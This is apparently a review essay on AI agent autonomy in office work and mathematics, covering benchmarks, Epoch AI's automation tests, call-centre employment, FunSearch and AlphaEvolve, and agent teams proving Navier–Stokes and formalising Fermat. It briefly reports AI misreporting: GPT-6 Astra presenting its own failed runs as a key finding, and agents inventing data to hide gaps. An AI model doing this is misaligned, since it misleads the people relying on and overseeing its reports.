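*Autonomy* can mean how much a system is able to do alone or how much its owner lets it do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses the first meaning, defining autonomy as the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably handle without help. This ability is growing fast. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, cites a benchmark on which the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every seven months, reaching two hours by mid-2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this 2026 model scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test, compared with 65.7 per cent for its predecessor,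 and took about half the time.

The freedom companies give agents seems to be growing more slowly. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study of 12 companies, rates each company's most advanced everyday use of agents from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as writing documentation or analysing faults, and people or tests checked the output before anyone relied on it. Nobody at that level reported an agent completing a whole stage of development by itself. Some participants were afraid of losing track of their own software because agents wrote it faster than people could review it.

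A supplier of banking software gives similar figures for its own product in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026). People stepped in to steer, clarify or review an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. A vendor has an incentive to report a low number, so the figure for an ordinary customer may well be higher.

These studies cover different questions and different companies, so they can't be combined to show a trend. They are consistent with offices giving agents longer and harder jobs while keeping a person involved at the end of each one.

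### Agents on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether agents could do its own employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it uses for its staff. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

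*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 per cent in October 2026. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from.

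Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

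Other tests of long office projects have had similar results. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model at the time, met every requirement on 3 per cent of the projects.

Being an agent is evidently not enough for open-ended work. This is compatible with the necessity explanation, which doesn't claim that every goal-directed component is good enough. These agents may also have lacked more than competence. A model that stops at its first attempt, though free to revise it, may be weak at pursuing a goal as well as at judging the result. To separate these weaknesses, someone would have to run the same models on the same tasks in a workflow whose designer could tell it when to start again.

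When a model scores 82 per cent, an employee still has to find and fix what is wrong, so the score doesn't mean that 82 per cent of the work is ready to hand over. Epoch's staff quickly delegate tasks that a model can complete. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

### What call centre jobs can show

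Call centres employ many people to do work that language models should be able to do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts their headcount at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the last eight showed a year-on-year fall in employment. The decline began in rich countries, around the time that AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until the launch of ChatGPT. Since then, they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

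The industry has instead grown in the Philippines, one of its centres. Employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, reaching 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Much of that growth may have come before the chatbots, since the period starts in 2016. The two sets of figures can both be right. If an American bank cuts 100 jobs at home and adds 60 in Manila, the world total falls by 40 even though the Philippine total rises by 60. Emma Harrington, an economist, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making labour easier to trade between countries because it makes language easier to trade. If so, AI would be moving some jobs to other countries as well as eliminating others.

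Neither set of figures shows what replaced the workers. Headcount would fall whether the company used a chatbot that follows a script or an agent that can investigate a complaint and issue a refund. It would also fall if customers gave up and solved the problem themselves, as many people had to do under Robodebt. A rising headcount wouldn't show that the work requires pursuing goals either, because people may be cheap to employ or callers may prefer them. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* mentions companies that dismissed their call centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards, a change that a yearly count could miss.

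*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs fell by 16 per cent relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work itself instead of assisting someone. This fits the idea that AI replaces rote work first, since beginners often get the more routine tasks, but payroll records don't show which tasks anyone did.

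### Why offices prefer workflows

Perhaps most office work is rote, or nearly so. The work on customs codes and insurance requests follows known stages, and Pan and colleagues noticed that builders mostly adapted existing business processes. Only this reading directly supports the availability explanation, because it implies that offices needed people only to interpret things like a doctor's notes or a badly written product description. It would not show whether the remaining, open-ended work needs goals. Firms presumably automate their most regular work first, so the systems in use so far make office work look more rote than it is.

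The builders' answers favour a different explanation, that agents are not yet reliable enough. Checking an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared agents with hired professionals on 16 tasks. The agents were at least 88 per cent faster and 90 per cent cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide gaps. When the professionals used AI to automate their work, they became 17.7 per cent slower, mostly because they spent time checking and correcting its output. If unreliability is the main reason offices use workflows, we would expect them to loosen those workflows as agents improve. Both explanations are consistent with that, since offices might also choose agents for convenience.

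Institutions may also value predictability apart from accuracy, because predictable mistakes are easier to catch. Suppose a workflow gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong, all of them among the 120 that contain foreign documents. An agent gets only 60 wrong, but they could be anywhere. Staff can catch all of the workflow's mistakes by checking the 120 foreign files, but they would have to check all 1,000 to catch the agent's, so the agent takes more work to supervise even though it is more accurate. *READY or Not* (2026) reports something similar with real models, two of which needed human oversight at rates of 39.2 and 29.6 per cent although their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

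An agent may also find the right answer but lack the authority to act on it. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) imagine an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. It may reserve a domestic flight if the new fare is at most $200 higher, but it has to ask before changing an international flight, however good its choice. Companies set similar limits for even very competent human employees. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years, because managers, business partners and regulators have to change what they permit.

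These reasons overlap, and a builder may have all of them. Better agents would help to separate them, because offices would probably raise the limit of ten steps if reliability were the obstacle, but keep it if they mainly wanted predictability, even where an agent made fewer mistakes. Pan and colleagues think human checks may well remain by design. For now, people deal with much of what the workflows can't handle. More than nine in ten of the surveyed systems served human users, who could notice when an answer didn't suit the purpose and decide what to do instead.

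## Mathematical discovery by search programs and by teams of AI agents

Offices let language models make few decisions, partly because people take so long to check the models' work. In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer that nobody knew how to find, so researchers can let AI try many approaches. In program search, a model only proposes candidates, and ordinary code determines what happens to them. Other researchers use teams of AI agents that plan the work, divide it up and criticise each other's results. Program search is harder to reconcile with the necessity explanation than agent teams are, because it has solved problems for which nobody could have listed the steps.

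### A million tries at one function

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, built at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. One problem it was applied to concerns lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 such lists. The task is to collect as many as possible without including any three whose digits add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. Nobody knows the size of the largest possible collection for lists of more than six digits.

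People wrote most of the program beforehand. It starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities.

The starting function gave every list the same priority. If the program breaks ties in counting order, it collects exactly the 2⁸ = 256 lists made only of 0s and 1s. It can't add a list containing a 2, because it has already chosen the two lists formed by replacing every 2 with 0 or every 2 with 1. With two digits, for example, 02 is forbidden because 00 + 01 + 02 = 03, which counts as 00.

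FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions from a store, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first. The model writes a third. A fixed evaluator runs the new function and counts the lists it collects. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or break the rule, and stores the others for later prompts. It keeps several separate populations of functions to avoid settling on one idea too early. From time to time it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving population.

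FunSearch took on the order of a million samples to find a function that collects 512 lists, twice as many as the starting function collects and more than anyone had found before.

The model's weights stayed frozen, and it kept no memory between rounds. Each call contained two functions and a request for another, so no call had 512 as its target. The loop as a whole is an optimizer, like the pipelines that choose among 40 patches, but its selections also shape the next round of proposals. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model instead of the best one available, and found that the exact choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code.

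Only the people running the loop could change its procedure. On a related problem with lists of twelve digits, they read the winning function and found that the digits fell into four groups of three. Rotating the digits within any one group, in every list at once, left the collection as a whole unchanged. They used this symmetry to get well beyond what the search had found.

### Who decides what counts as better

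AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses the same kind of loop on a wider range of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, a language model that varies the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. The evaluator only had to check for overlaps and add the radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586.

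*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this "goal-directed generation", because writing code without evaluating it would be aimless. But the direction comes from a score that the loop can't change. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) advises mathematicians to treat the scoring code as "immutable mathematics", since changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. Choosing the score can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions.

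Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the gain from search with the gain from reformulating the problem. On one AlphaEvolve problem, where lower is better, search had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that a search could cover more kinds of function, and every method they tried reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large.

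The search methods differed less. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 for each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best one did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine. Sampling in rounds, with some earlier programs in the prompt, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six. This simple method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on four problems. It did worse on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, where it found an arrangement of 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve found one of 593.

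So once a person has turned a problem into a score, parts without goals can search for something nobody has found before. This is more than rote work, and it counts in favour of the availability explanation. But formulating the problem is also open-ended, and the people who did it were still pursuing the goal.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians couldn't settle whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do when a smooth force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

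OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The model ran as groups of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's flow always stays smooth, while others tried to disprove it.

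Then nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by solving a related problem, about fluids without internal friction, in roughly 50 hours. The staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The staff later used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such help finished the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version that a computer can verify.

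The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Credit is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that rumours of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had reached OpenAI before it finished. OpenAI denies having seen any of that work.

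A fixed program could have done some of the coordinating. FunSearch, for example, keeps its populations apart for a while and then copies the best results across by a rule. OpenAI's staff did this by judgement, and they also decided that success on one problem justified giving most of their computing power to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both the agents and the staff were goal-directed, so the project can't show how well either would have done without the other.

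### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, rather than new mathematics. Mathematicians leave out steps they find obvious, but a Lean proof must include them, and people had expected the translation to take years.

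In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines and about six billion tokens, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what this kind of translation can now do.

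The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University lab that describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which pieces were still unproved. The agents had the same goal before and after the move, but at first, like the volunteers who passed a stranger's program along every ten minutes, they lacked memory and context.

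One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, but people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record, shows how much the agents revised their own steps. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another spotted a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent found that a step estimated at a few days depended on one of the project's hardest results, which the agents had estimated would take months. On the ninth, an agent thought of an elegant shortcut but returned to its original plan when it realised the shortcut needed a tool nobody had built yet. A goal-directed component revises its steps in this way by definition. Claude chose most of these excerpts itself, though, so they may make the work look more deliberate than it usually was.

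*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents had a newer model, a general-purpose shared database, and a lead agent instructed to divide the work among 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens. Their job was easier, because they also received 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 results already proved in the earlier run. Still, nobody told them what to do next during the run, although 19 automatic reminders of the time left encouraged the lead to keep going. An agent did the steering that a person had done before, but the designers appointed that agent, so the experiment doesn't show that the team needed a lead.

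### Why the builders used agents

OpenAI and Anthropic could have put the same models into a fixed procedure, and they chose agents. De Prony had no such choice when he hired his adders, so the companies' decision is better evidence for the necessity explanation than all the clerks in history. How much better depends on how likely they were to use agents anyway. OpenAI wanted to find out what its new model could do, and both companies sell agents. Suppose there was a 95 per cent chance that they would choose agents if the work needed goal-directed parts, and a 70 per cent chance if it didn't. Someone who started at 50 per cent should then move to

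0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.35) = 58 per cent.

With the invented figures used earlier for institutions full of people, the probability rose only to 51.

Other researchers were still choosing program search in 2026. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that such searches are particularly good at discovering complex constructions.

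The choice of method may therefore depend mostly on whether an unfinished answer has a useful score. If one packing of circles scores 2.61 and another 2.62, a search program can keep the second and build on it. It is hard to write a formula that scores a proof with a false step in the middle, but a person or an agent can read the proof and see that the first half is worth saving.

The Fermat project did have something like a score, because anyone could count the statements still to prove. A fixed program could have taken each open statement, asked a model for 40 proofs, checked them in Lean, and asked for a way to split the statement if all 40 failed. Designers could also have added a check for false statements, since the agents usually made one before starting work. It is harder to think of a rule for detecting that a task expected to take a few days would really take months, but a good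 enough model might have corrected the estimate if the program had requested one at every step. Anthropic's accounts of the 11-day run don't mention any attempt to use such a program.

### What a fair comparison would need

These successes show that agents, with some help from people, are sufficient to solve certain very hard problems. To show that agents are necessary, somebody would have to give another method the same model and computing power and see it fail. OpenAI reports no such comparison for Navier–Stokes.

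It isn't obvious how one would have turned out. If a serious attempt at a proof takes a million tokens, 130 billion tokens would pay for 130,000 separate attempts. If each has one chance in 100,000 of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99999¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 73 per cent.

With one chance in ten million, it is 1.3 per cent. Nobody has published the real figure, and it could easily be lower.

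Researchers have compared methods given equal numbers of tokens on easier problems, but all the methods were fixed procedures. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each of several methods 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 programming-contest problems that have no known exact solution. Generating roughly 96 programs independently and keeping the best scored 1,426 points on average. A version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402, partly because its long prompts used so many tokens that it tested only 27 programs. The best method scored 1,560 by making short attempts, in each of which the model wrote one program and revised it up to five times based on its test results.

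This supports the argument that adapting to results helps. But fixed rules determined when the model revised and when it started over, so the winning method didn't need an agent. Xu and colleagues also mention CORAL, a system of autonomous coding agents. CORAL limits its runs by time, doesn't count tokens and can't stop at a set number of them, so it doesn't fit this kind of test.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) instead varies how much freedom agents have in a computer security task. In one setup, 45 agents looking for flaws in 15 software projects shared a forum and chose where to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code to which the independent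 agents were restricted, and within that code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The free agents seem to have gained mainly by searching places that nobody had assigned to the independent agents, though a designer could have assigned those places too.

A fair test in mathematics would also need to define what counts as working without agents. A model that writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers may change its approach many times, much as Yudkowsky expected of any machine that did real research. If 130,000 such answers had solved Navier–Stokes, the proof would have needed no teams, messages or tools, but the model would still have been choosing and revising its own steps, though only within a single answer.

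### Problems people chose and computers could check

People picked the problem in each of these projects. The Clay Mathematics Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list in 2000, and OpenAI chose it again when the related result made it look promising. The agents had to reach a goal that someone else had stated exactly, which is considerably easier than deciding what a hospital or a ministry should aim to do.

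Anyone can also check the results without trusting the system that produced them. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem into a single project, whose build fails if any step is missing or if the proof relies on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Two outside checking programs then accepted the proof. With checks like these, it hardly matters if most agents are careless, or even if some pursue their own aims, as long as the team eventually produces a proof that passes.

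Much other work has no such check. In the same study that counted software flaws, Anthropic had teams of agents each spend 12 hours writing an online fantasy game. The games had inscrutable interfaces and didn't run at a speed people could play. Assigning the agents to specialised teams or putting a chief executive over them made little difference. Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste and concluded that the models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.
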